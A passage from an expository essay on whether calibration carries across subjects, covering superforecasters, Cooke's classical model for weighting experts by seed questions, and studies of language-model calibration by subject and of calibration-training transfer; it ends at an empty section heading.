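Superforecasters included lawyers, pharmacists, photographers and computer scientists. Mellers, Baker and colleagues call them "super-generalists" because the tournaments covered too many topics for anyone to be an expert in all of them. If generalists forecast better than specialists even in the specialists' own field, a good general record would be a good reason to trust someone on a new subject.

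There is some evidence that forecasting skill extends across topics. In research Tetlock published in 2005, political experts forecast events up to five years ahead and often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance. Goldstein and others found in a 2016 analysis, cited by Mellers, Baker and colleagues, that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by roughly 30% on the same questions.

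The comparison with the analysts is uneven. The superforecasters were the top 2% of a large group, chosen for their accuracy, whereas intelligence agencies hire analysts for other reasons as well. The analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, in which people trade on what will happen, so part of the gap may be due to how each side's forecasts were combined. A fairer test would compare the most accurate generalists with the most accurate specialists and combine both groups' forecasts the same way.

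Clements (2020), in *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, found evidence that some professional economic forecasters give better probabilities than others, although some studies of single-number forecasts had found no such differences. An average over all specialists would therefore hide the most skilled ones. For this reason, Atanasov and Himmelstein distinguish expertise, which a CV can show, from forecasting skill, which only scored forecasts can show. They roughly rank five kinds of evidence of forecasting skill from strongest to weakest and put expertise last.

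Knowledge of the subject still helps. In the Good Judgment Project, political knowledge predicted accuracy about as well as abstract reasoning did, and superforecasters scored above the average forecaster on measures of acquired knowledge. They were generalists within world affairs, a field they followed closely, so their success doesn't show that they would forecast chemistry better than chemists.

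*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the evidence on forecasts several years ahead as scant but consistent with preferring superforecasters. It cites a survey in which people predicted the effects of economic development programmes after two to nine years. Superforecasters were better than academics at giving ranges likely to contain the true effects, although the academics had more reason to know the subject. This is closer to a test of calibration than most of the tournament results, but it covers only one field and doesn't show whether the superforecasters' ranges were as well calibrated there as on geopolitics.

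## Can test questions show which experts to trust?

Governments and companies often need a number that nobody can measure in practice, such as how wide a toxic cloud would be 50 km from its source. They then turn to expert elicitation, a set of formal procedures for obtaining and combining expert judgments (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). The experts usually disagree, and few have a tournament record, so the organisers need another way to decide how much weight to give each opinion.

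Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the classical model. Experts estimate the unknown quantities, called targets, and also answer seed questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the targets. The method therefore depends on calibration carrying over from the seed questions to the targets.

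Seed questions are usually about something measurable and close to the target. In *Expert judgement*, Goossens and Cooke give the example of a toxic cloud, whose spread can be measured at 1 km but not at 50 km. Similarly, nobody tests how poisonous a substance is to humans, but tests on other species exist. Goossens and Cooke argue that seed questions must be available in principle for any suitable problem, because without relevant measurements nobody would be an expert on it.

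### How the model scores an expert

For each quantity, the expert gives three numbers, judging that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

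Here are two invented experts who have each answered ten seeds.

| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Ines | Otto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% number | 5% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Between the 5% and 50% numbers | 45% | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Between the 50% and 95% numbers | 45% | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Above the 95% number | 5% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Otto is badly overconfident, since his 90% ranges contained the true value only four times out of ten. To measure the mismatch, Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, uses the statistic

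2N Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seeds, s the share of true values that fell in an interval, p the expected share, and the sum runs over the four intervals. For Otto this gives

20 × [2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45)] ≈ 15.0

If an expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, this statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that such an expert would show a mismatch at least this large. Otto's score is about 0.002. Ines's statistic is 0.9 and her score is 0.83, the highest possible on ten seeds.

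The score measures the strength of the evidence against an expert, not the size of the calibration error. If Otto had the same shares on 20 seeds, his score would drop to about 0.000001, although he would be no more overconfident. So scores are comparable only between experts who answered the same number of questions.

Ines could have got a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be of any use, so the model also measures informativeness. For each quantity, the analyst takes an interval slightly wider than the one that holds all the experts' numbers (and, for a seed, the true value). Informativeness is

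Σ p ln(p/r)

where r is the share of that interval taken up by each of the expert's four parts. (For quantities that vary over many orders of magnitude, analysts use a logarithmic scale.) If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is their calibration score times their informativeness score. Suppose Ines's ranges are typically like the wider ones and Otto's like the narrower ones. Her weight is 0.83 × 0.55, or about 0.46, and his is 0.002 × 1.15, or about 0.002. She counts about 200 times as much as he does, even though his answers are about twice as informative. The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives it the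 best score on the seeds.

Experts on real panels differ even more than this. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. The best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst's. Colson and Cooke (2018) report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate.

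Tournaments mostly use the Brier score, which Cooke rejects because forecasters with good resolution can score well despite bad calibration. In his example, a badly calibrated weather forecaster who perfectly separates rainy days from dry ones gets a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The classical model scores calibration separately, so its results are more direct evidence of whether calibration carries over between domains than most tournament results are.

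### Do the weights work on new questions?

Researchers can rarely check whether the experts with high weights were right about the targets, because organisers ask experts precisely when they can't get the answer any other way. Cooke mentions a few studies whose targets were later observed, but he doesn't report how the weights performed on them. Almost all the published evidence instead comes from splitting the seeds. Researchers set the weights using some of the seeds, then use the rest to compare the weighted forecast with one that weights all the experts equally.

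Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to ask how well the model does on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest, and predicted the missing one. Cooke responded the same year by splitting the seeds in half in 13 studies, each with at least 16 seeds, and using each half to predict the other. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke then applied their code to the 33 newer studies, and recommend using 80% of the seeds to set the weights.

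| Test | Split | Performance weights beat equal weights in |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One seed left out at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke, 2008 | Half and half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | 26 of 33 studies |

If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 9 of 14 studies about 21% of the time, so Clemen's result is weak evidence either way. They would win at least 26 of 33 only about 0.1% of the time. In the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), Cooke says that adding the most recent studies brings the share of wins to 84%.

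Outsiders have found weaker results. Lin and Cheng used Clemen's method on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but the advantage was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40 studies. Colson and Cooke object that the scores in those papers differ greatly from the original ones, and that Eggstaff's is the only code anyone has checked fully against the standard software. They may be right about the code, but the favourable results still come mostly from Cooke and people who worked with him.

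Cooke also argues that leaving out one seed at a time is biased against his model. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads. The experts did equally well, so the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert looks four times as good as the second on the other nine tosses. The combined forecast for heads then rises to 68%, which gives the omitted tail only 32%. An omitted head also gets only 32%. Over all ten tosses, these forecasts give the actual results about 1% of the probability that the 50% forecast gave them.

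The example is unusually harsh because the tosses split evenly. If a fair coin lands heads seven times out of ten, leaving one out makes the weights look better than they would on new tosses. Over many samples these errors cancel, at least for a score calculated separately for each toss. They may not cancel for Cooke's calibration score, which is calculated from all the answers together. His objection therefore has some merit, but a single example can't show how much.

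### Where the advantage comes from

Performance weights do better than equal weights mainly because they produce narrower ranges. When Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seeds to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecast had about three-quarters of the equal-weighted forecast's calibration score on the remaining seeds, but was twice as informative. They consider the loss of calibration small, because calibration scores typically vary ten-thousandfold within a panel of five experts. Still, equal weights would have been slightly better for anyone who mainly wants good calibration.

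Equal weights do well on calibration partly because averaging experts who disagree gives a wide range. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity is between 10 and 20, and another is 90% sure that it is between 40 and 50, the average covers both ranges. A panel of overconfident experts can therefore be well calibrated as a group, as long as their ranges differ enough. So the comparison with equal weights is a poor test of whether each expert's calibration carries over from one seed question to the next.

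Other evidence suggests that test questions can, to some extent, show which experts to trust. In studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, the performance-weighted forecast scored 1.54 times as high as the equal-weighted one on held-out test questions, compared with 1.14 times in the other studies. If differences between experts were luck, performance weights should help no more in the first group than in the second. In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke also cites a 2008 analysis by Lin and Bier, who found differences in calibration between experts that chance did not seem to explain.

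Researchers at George Washington University have tried a more direct test. They shuffle the answers to each question among the members of a panel, creating artificial experts whose scores differ only by luck. If real experts were interchangeable, the original panel should look like a shuffled one. According to Cooke, the first results clearly reject that hypothesis. But this only shows that some experts are consistently better than others within a set of seeds, not that the same people will be better on the targets.

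Splitting the seed questions has this limitation too. Both halves of the toxic-cloud set are about clouds at 1 km, so a good result on the second half shows only that scores carry over between similar questions in one subject. It doesn't show whether they carry over to questions about clouds at 50 km, where wind and terrain may matter in ways an expert has never had to think about.

### The case for equal weights

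Researchers who prefer equal weights point out that simple averages are hard to beat. Goossens and Cooke themselves cite a 1999 review by Clemen and Winkler in which complicated methods of combining experts' judgments seemed to do worse than simple mathematical rules. The same review found that the best individual in a group often does better than the group. Cooke sees this as a reason to seek the best individuals, but an organiser still has to identify them in advance.

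Ten seeds are not many for comparing experts' calibration. In Cooke's own simulations, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated expert on ten seeds. Even 50 seeds don't reliably distinguish perfect calibration from ranges that contain the true value 80% of the time. The weights can also be unstable, even in a study with 23 seeds, more than twice the usual number. In that study, of how radioactive material spreads through the air, the leading expert had 77% of the total weight, but removing a single seed could cut this to 41% or raise it to 100%.

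In some studies, weighting experts by their seed scores favored the wrong people. In the San Diego study, which had eight experts, performance weights had a combined score of 0.61 on the seeds used to set them, compared with 0.36 for equal weights. On held-out seeds, performance weights did worse than equal weights, however many seeds the researchers used to set them. In a study on fistula, all eight experts scored poorly overall. Cooke suggests that one of them may have done well on one or two questions by luck, received most of the weight, and then done badly on the rest.

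Clemen also asked whether the model gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question. The calibration score depends on the whole set of answers, so an expert could in theory capture the true value 90% of the time by giving nine enormous ranges and one that is certain to miss. The informativeness score is a partial safeguard. Cooke also answers that in the long run, experts maximize their expected score only by stating what they believe, although ten seeds are hardly a long run. He adds that cheating would be easy to spot, and that he and his colleagues have suspected only one expert of it.

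The most serious objection is that the seeds may not represent the targets. In *Building on Foundations*, Cooke calls this "just a bald assumption" and asks critics whether they would give equal weight on the targets to an expert who was accurate and informative on the seeds and one who was massively overconfident. If they would, he says, the seeds have failed in their purpose.

Most people would rightly trust the first expert more. But this shows only that seed scores deserve some weight, and the model counted Ines 200 times as much as Otto after ten questions. If we were only moderately confident that Otto's overconfidence would carry over to the target questions, we might count Ines two or three times as much. Performance weights and equal weights both rest on extreme assumptions about how far calibration carries over, and a sensible weight for most panels is probably somewhere between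 them.

### Would general-knowledge questions do?

Good seeds are hard to find because the analyst has to know the field well enough to find measurements that the experts haven't already seen. Almanac questions, such as those about the populations of countries, would be much easier to write, and the analyst could give the same set to volcanologists and bankers. If calibration were a general trait, these questions would also identify the right experts.

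*Calibration and Information in Expert Resolution* (Cooke, Mendel and Thijs, 1988), one of the first studies with the classical model, compared experienced and inexperienced experts on questions from their field and on almanac questions. Performance on the almanac questions did not predict performance in the experts' own field. The two groups did about equally well on questions outside their field, but the experienced experts did much better on questions within it.

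The almanac scores might have predicted nothing because the tests were short, which lets noise hide a real correlation. The comparison between the two groups is harder to dismiss. Almanac questions would have given both groups about the same weight, although one deserved much more. This is why users of the classical model insist on seed questions from the experts' own field.

The pilot of the Forecasting Proficiency Test supports the same conclusion, since calibration on general knowledge was among its least informative measures. But the studies of students' quizzes and exams described earlier found that overconfidence was somewhat consistent from one subject to another. An almanac test may therefore show who habitually gives ranges that are too narrow, but not who knows enough about volcanoes to justify narrow ranges.

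Even then, the information would not justify weights like the classical model's. If overconfidence on almanac questions correlates at 0.3 with overconfidence in the field, an expert who is two standard deviations above average in overconfidence on the almanac questions should be only about 0.6 standard deviations above average in the field. That might be a reason to look at the expert's ranges more carefully, but not to ignore them.

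A low score on unfamiliar questions can also underrate a good expert. *Expertise in the Field Fades in the Lab* compares experts' predictions about professional basketball with their answers to a laboratory task that had the same logical structure. The experts gave probabilities for single games and for whole series, which have to be consistent with each other. For example, a team with a 60% chance of winning each game has a 71% chance of winning a best-of-seven series. Their basketball predictions were consistent, and more so than novices', but their laboratory answers were much less consistent. They may have tried less hard in the laboratory, or they may have learned the skill on basketball without being able to apply it to an abstract problem. The study tested consistency, not calibration, but an organiser who relied on the laboratory task could have turned away people who were good at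 the job.

Reputation isn't a good substitute for test questions. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compares experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their right answers. But they were at least as confident as non-experts in their wrong answers, and their resolution was similarly low. When Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008) weighted experts by how often other researchers cited them, the combined forecasts did about as well as with equal weights. Asking experts to rate one another may be worse. Cooke and Aspinall (2013) report that in the few studies that tried it, the experts' rankings of one another correlated negatively with their scores on the test questions.

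## Is a language model equally well calibrated in every subject?

A language model's calibration varies by subject. This should be easier to measure in models than in human experts, because a model can answer thousands of questions in many subjects, while an expert on a panel might answer only ten seed questions, which leaves a lot to chance. In tests published in 2026, the expected calibration error (ECE) of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 5 points on science trivia and 50 on logic puzzles. Difficulty explains much of this variation but not all of it, and the model with the lowest error in one subject can have the highest in another.

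### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking the model to state it, by using the probabilities the model computes for each token (a word or word fragment), or by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answer is the same. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the first as the measure of confidence. They also used a hybrid method, recording the probability a model gives to the token for "true" after it reads its own answer.

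These methods can give different results for which subjects a model is well calibrated in. Token probabilities depend on wording. In an example from Jiang, Araki and colleagues' *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), "devoted", the right description of a character, got a probability of 0.04, while "dedicated" got 0.94. Token probabilities may therefore understate a model's confidence in subjects where an answer can be phrased in many ways, but not on multiple-choice questions where the answer is a single letter.

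Agreement among repeated answers measures consistency, not correctness. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time, whereas its errors in a long calculation probably vary between attempts. Agreement may therefore be a better guide to whether an answer is right in mathematics than in trivia.

A language model's stated confidence depends partly on habit. On one set of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% about 91% of the time. If a model states 90% or 95% confidence for almost every answer, its calibration error in a subject depends mostly on its accuracy in that subject.

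Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models. Stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE. But the comparison is a little unfair to token probabilities, because the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, whether or not C is right.

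### How training changed calibration

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tested whether three early models (T5, BART and GPT-2) were well calibrated on questions about science, common sense, news and other subjects. Their answer was "a relatively emphatic no". The models were often overconfident, with probabilities close to 0 or 1. For example, T5 assigned 100% confidence to the answer that oxygen and sugar are the products of respiration, when they are the products of photosynthesis.

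Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that language models were well calibrated on various kinds of multiple-choice question, and that larger models did better. They also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before seeing any proposed answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

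OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found that post-training made the model's answer probabilities less well calibrated. Post-training is the further training, partly on human feedback, that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that calibration got worse because the systems that score answers during this training tend to give higher scores to confident ones.

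Later work found that post-trained models can still give useful confidence estimates if researchers ask them to state one. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes evidence that these stated estimates can be more reliable than the models' token probabilities. Stated confidence is still usually too high. Across all the questions in Michael and colleagues' study, it averaged 88%, while accuracy averaged 79%. None of these results shows whether post-training harms calibration equally in every subject.

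Models trained to reason at length before answering seem better calibrated on some tasks. In LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, a model guesses how long an American of a given sex and age will live, and estimates the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from official life tables. Five reasoning models and six chat models guessed almost equally well (scoring 54% and 53%), but the reasoning models had an average ECE of 4 points, compared with 15 for the chat models.

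Some of the reasoning models had apparently memorised the life tables. That can't explain the whole difference, because two Claude models that showed almost no sign of memorisation had ECEs of only 4 and 6 points. The advantage did not extend to science trivia, where the average ECE was 6 or 7 points for both groups.

### The same models on different questions

This table shows results for three of the eleven models in Michael and colleagues' study. Each cell gives average stated confidence, accuracy and ECE, all in percentage points.

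| Questions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false trivia (BoolQ) | 93 / 85 / 8 | 96 / 85 / 11 | 83 / 86 / 4 |
| Science trivia (SciQ) | 92 / 97 / 5 | 93 / 98 / 4 | 83 / 98 / 15 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 79 / 93 / 15 | 87 / 94 / 10 | 76 / 98 / 22 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT) | 86 / 36 / 50 | 100 / 95 / 5 | 82 / 97 / 15 |
| Life expectancy (LifeEval) | 60 / 55 / 9 | 57 / 54 / 3 | 54 / 54 / 3 |
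| Judging supplied answers (HaluEval) | 76 / 52 / 24 | 61 / 52 / 11 | 54 / 52 / 2 |

In HaluEval, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, so accuracy there is the share of those answers that were true. That share is the same for every model, about half.

All three models' calibration errors vary a lot in size and direction from subject to subject. GPT-4o was 14 points underconfident on reading comprehension and 50 points overconfident on logic puzzles. Raising its confidence on the puzzles to correct for the error seen in reading would have made it even more overconfident.

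Newer models vary as well. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- exact calculation
- recalling a particular word of a well-known book
- facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

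Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. On the unknowable questions, the better models usually gave 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but they were correct more often than that. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall, yet slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Each category had only 50 questions, so a difference of several points could be luck, but Flash-Lite's overall ECE of 34 points is far too large to be explained by luck.

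Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best calibrated, with an ECE of 7 points overall, and it was underconfident in all four categories. (A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had an ECE of 5.)

Calibration errors are much larger on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of academic subjects. At its release in early 2025, models typically got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. The most accurate model on its leaderboard now gets 55% right, with a calibration error of 39 points. These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so they are at least as large as ECE. Newer models are more accurate still, and Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80% right on a refined subset of 1,000 questions.

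In the February 2026 results for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46 points. Almost all of that error must be overconfidence, because a model that is right only 34% of the time can't be underconfident by much. So a model that was modestly underconfident in every category of one test was severely overconfident on another.

The way the organisers chose the questions probably exaggerates the contrast. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models got wrong, which favours questions on which models are confidently mistaken. Some of the official answers may also have been wrong, which would make a model that confidently gave the right answer look overconfident. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined were wrong, and the benchmark's team confirmed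 part of the finding.

### When accuracy is equal

Language models show the hard-easy effect, as people do. LifeEval shows this within a single subject, because its questions differ mainly in how precise the guess has to be. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true chance of being right was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 81% and the true chance was 92%. The same models went from overconfident to underconfident without a change of subject.

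But calibration still differs between subjects when accuracy is about the same. DeepSeek-R1 got 95% of the logic puzzles and 94% of the reading questions right. It was 4 points overconfident on the puzzles and 7 points underconfident on the reading. The sets are small (86 and 173 questions), but the 11-point difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

All eleven models were also less confident on reading than on science trivia, although four of them got slightly more of the reading questions right. Jonsson and Allwood's Swedish students were likewise more confident on the test where they did worse. The models may have been less confident on reading because those questions often ask which option best describes a passage, and several options can look plausible.

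The format of a task can affect calibration even more than its subject does. On LifeEval, Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 50% and its accuracy was 54%. On HaluEval, where 52% of the supplied answers were true, its average confidence was 96%. The HaluEval prompt told models that they had given the supplied answer earlier, which may have raised Claude Sonnet 4's confidence in it. Most of the other models reported much lower confidence on HaluEval.

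Yang and colleagues held accuracy equal in a different way. They first compared pairs of models on the same questions, and found that the further one model was ahead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67). Then they reweighted the more accurate model's right and wrong answers so that its accuracy matched the other's. In some settings, this reversed which model looked better calibrated in more than half of the comparisons.

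But the reweighting can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose one perfectly calibrated model always gives 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while another always gives 60% and is right 60% of the time. If we reweight the first model's answers to match the second's accuracy, the first will look 20 points overconfident. To compare subjects, it seems better to choose two in which a model is about equally accurate without reweighting, as DeepSeek-R1 was on logic and reading.

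### Does the ranking of models stay the same?

Michael and colleagues' results suggest that the models that are best calibrated in one subject are often not the best calibrated in another. Of their eleven models, o3 had the lowest expected calibration error on true/false trivia and the highest on science trivia.

Their figures imply roughly these rank correlations among the eleven models on three of the question sets:

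| Question sets | Average confidence | Overconfidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false trivia and science trivia | 0.49 | 0.81 | −0.54 |
| True/false trivia and reading | 0.65 | 0.76 | −0.63 |
| Science trivia and reading | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Models that were more overconfident on one set were also more overconfident on the others, even more consistently than people are. But the ranking by calibration error reversed between true/false trivia and the other two sets. Ten of the eleven models were overconfident on true/false trivia, so those that gave lower confidence ratings had smaller errors. They had larger errors on science trivia and reading, where ten of the eleven models were underconfident.

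o3 resembles Ben, the invented person who says 65% whatever the question. Its average confidence was between 82% and 83% on true/false trivia, science trivia and logic puzzles, while its accuracy ranged from 86% to 98%. It looked well calibrated where its usual number happened to fit.

Across the 15 pairs of question sets, the rank correlation in ECE averaged only about 0.2. With eleven models, each correlation has a standard error of around 0.3, and several of the models are closely related, so most of the individual correlations are weak evidence. Overconfidence on other question sets predicted overconfidence on the logic puzzles less well, with correlations of 0.27 for true/false trivia and 0.39 for science trivia. The models differed much more in ability on the puzzles, with some solving 97% and others about a third.

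A larger study, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026), also found that confidence carries over from one test to another. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about their own abilities, such as whether they could answer a question without a supporting paragraph. Models that answered yes more often on one test usually did so on the others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. That figure comes from five tests on only two benchmarks, so some of the comparisons are within a single subject.

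Moran and Whiting found little sign that models' confidence reflects their own particular strengths. They sampled a model's yes-or-no answers 20 times per question and compared them with the consensus of all the models. The consensus usually predicted better whether the model would be right. Ranking general knowledge questions by the consensus placed a question Claude 3 Haiku got right above one it got wrong 75% of the time, compared with 62% when ranking by Haiku's own answers. Models may therefore differ mainly in how readily they express confidence.

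Resolution also varies by subject. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured it from the token probabilities of four small models answering trivia questions. All four had weaker resolution in science and technology than in history and politics, arts and literature, or geography.

The ranking of the models was less certain. An earlier version of the paper used an automatic grader that failed to recognize many correct answers inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected this, one model's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its confidence dropped from most informative of the four models to third most informative. A grading error that affects some subjects or models more than others can easily look like a difference in calibration.

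In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer on tasks such as learning invented words and comparing quantities. Twelve of the models changed their general pattern of withdrawals from one task to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by 8 percentage points on one task and 93 on another. But it got only two of the 88 questions wrong on the second task, so the 93-point gap depends on whether it withdrew those two answers.

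No published study appears to have tested directly whether models keep the same calibration ranking from subject to subject. Yang and colleagues compared models within each set of questions, and the *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives one calibration error for all subjects together. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) treats the related question of whether models' self-monitoring is consistent across domains as open. A direct test would need many unrelated models, subjects of similar difficulty, and two separate sets of questions in each subject to show how well the ranking repeats when the subject stays the same.

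## Does calibration training on one task improve a model on others?

Calibration training on one kind of question often improves a language model's calibration on other kinds, but sometimes worsens it. Much of the transferred effect is a general tendency to state lower confidence, which helps on questions that are hard for the model and can hurt on easy ones.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), the first well-known test, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction problems. The model stayed moderately well calibrated on multiplication, division, and problems with more than one right answer. These tasks are all arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about transfer to medicine or law. Training questions of the same type also all had the same target confidence, so GPT-3 could do well by learning which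 types of question it tended to get wrong, without judging individual answers.

Researchers have since tried three kinds of intervention. One is to fine-tune the model to state its confidence more accurately. Another leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate predictor, which uses the numbers the model computes internally to estimate whether an answer is right. The third, which takes the least compute, applies a recalibration rule such as Platt scaling to adjust the stated confidence afterwards, without using the question.

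### From general questions to medicine and law

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They had the model answer each training question ten times and counted how many answers matched the most common one. They then measured how often answers with that much agreement were right. If answers with eight matches out of ten were right 35% of the time, they trained the model to state about 35% confidence in them.

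The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA. The researchers tested the models on clinical cases, legal reasoning and common misconceptions. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Model | Test questions | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Also trained to compare questions |
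|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Medical (MetaMedQA) | 23 | 18 | 15 |
| | Legal (LegalBench) | 33 | 20 | 15 |
| | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 10 | 18 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Medical | 27 | 9 | 5 |
| | Legal | 34 | 8 | 3 |
| | Misconceptions | 8 | 18 | 18 |

Both models improved on the medical and legal questions but got worse on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, probably because the training questions were unusually hard. Steyvers and colleagues left out many questions on which all ten answers agreed, and GPT-4.1-mini got only 21% to 49% right on test questions they selected the same way. A model trained on such questions learns to state low confidence. That helps where the model was badly overconfident, but on TruthfulQA GPT-4.1-mini was right 81% of the time and its confidence was only 10 points off before training. The course for intelligence analysts similarly lowered their confidence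 even on questions where they were already underconfident.

Besides making the models more cautious, the training improved their resolution, which can be measured by how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (50% is chance). For GPT-4.1-mini, this rose from 71% to 75% on the medical questions and from 67% to 73% on the misconceptions. Its accuracy barely changed, so the improvement didn't come from answering more questions correctly.

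The improvement mostly did not carry over to another way of reporting confidence. Training a model to state its confidence did not reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on these comparisons did not reliably improve its stated confidence. Training on both gave the lowest calibration error on medical and legal questions (last column).

### Training on mathematics alone

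Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Part of the reward was for honest confidence. If a model states probability p and its true chance of being right is q, its expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the model says, so the penalty is lowest when p = q.

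The model states its confidence twice, once before it starts reasoning and once after it has answered. The early estimate is trained to match the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed, and the later one to match whether this answer is right. All 30,000 training problems were math problems with numerical answers. The table gives the ECE of the later estimate on four kinds of question, for models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. It also includes the same models before this training and after training that rewarded only right answers.

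| Questions | 7B: before | 7B: right answers only | 7B: CALIBER | 30B: before | 30B: right answers only | 30B: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21 | 21 | 3 | 14 | 16 | 2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42 | 61 | 9 | 25 | 40 | 3 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 28 | 32 | 8 | 30 | 42 | 11 |
| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 72 | 79 | 30 | 89 | 94 | 40 |

This is strong evidence that calibration training can carry over from mathematics to science and trivia, although the science set has only 198 questions, so the 3 could easily have been 5 or 6. The training carried over much less well to SimpleQA. The models had trained on problems they solved about 80% of the time, and they did not lower their confidence nearly enough on SimpleQA, where they got about 5% of the answers right.

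Overconfidence also carries over between tasks. Rewarding the models only for right answers in mathematics made them more overconfident on all three other sets. The 30B model's ECE and accuracy add up to between 99% and 100% on every set, including the one where it was almost always wrong, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% throughout.

In one of the methods that Finlay and colleagues used for comparison, the model states its confidence only before it reasons. With this method, the 30B model had an ECE of 2 points on mathematics, as good as CALIBER's, but its resolution there was no better than chance. Its ECE on the other sets was 19, 18 and 76 points. These results would be expected if the model gave about 80% confidence on every question, which would be close to its 83% accuracy on mathematics.

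Even among more useful methods, calibration on the training subject poorly predicted calibration elsewhere. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the early and late estimates, the 7B model stayed about as well calibrated on mathematics, but its ECE rose from 8 to 13 points on trivia and from 30 to 53 on SimpleQA.

### Separate predictors

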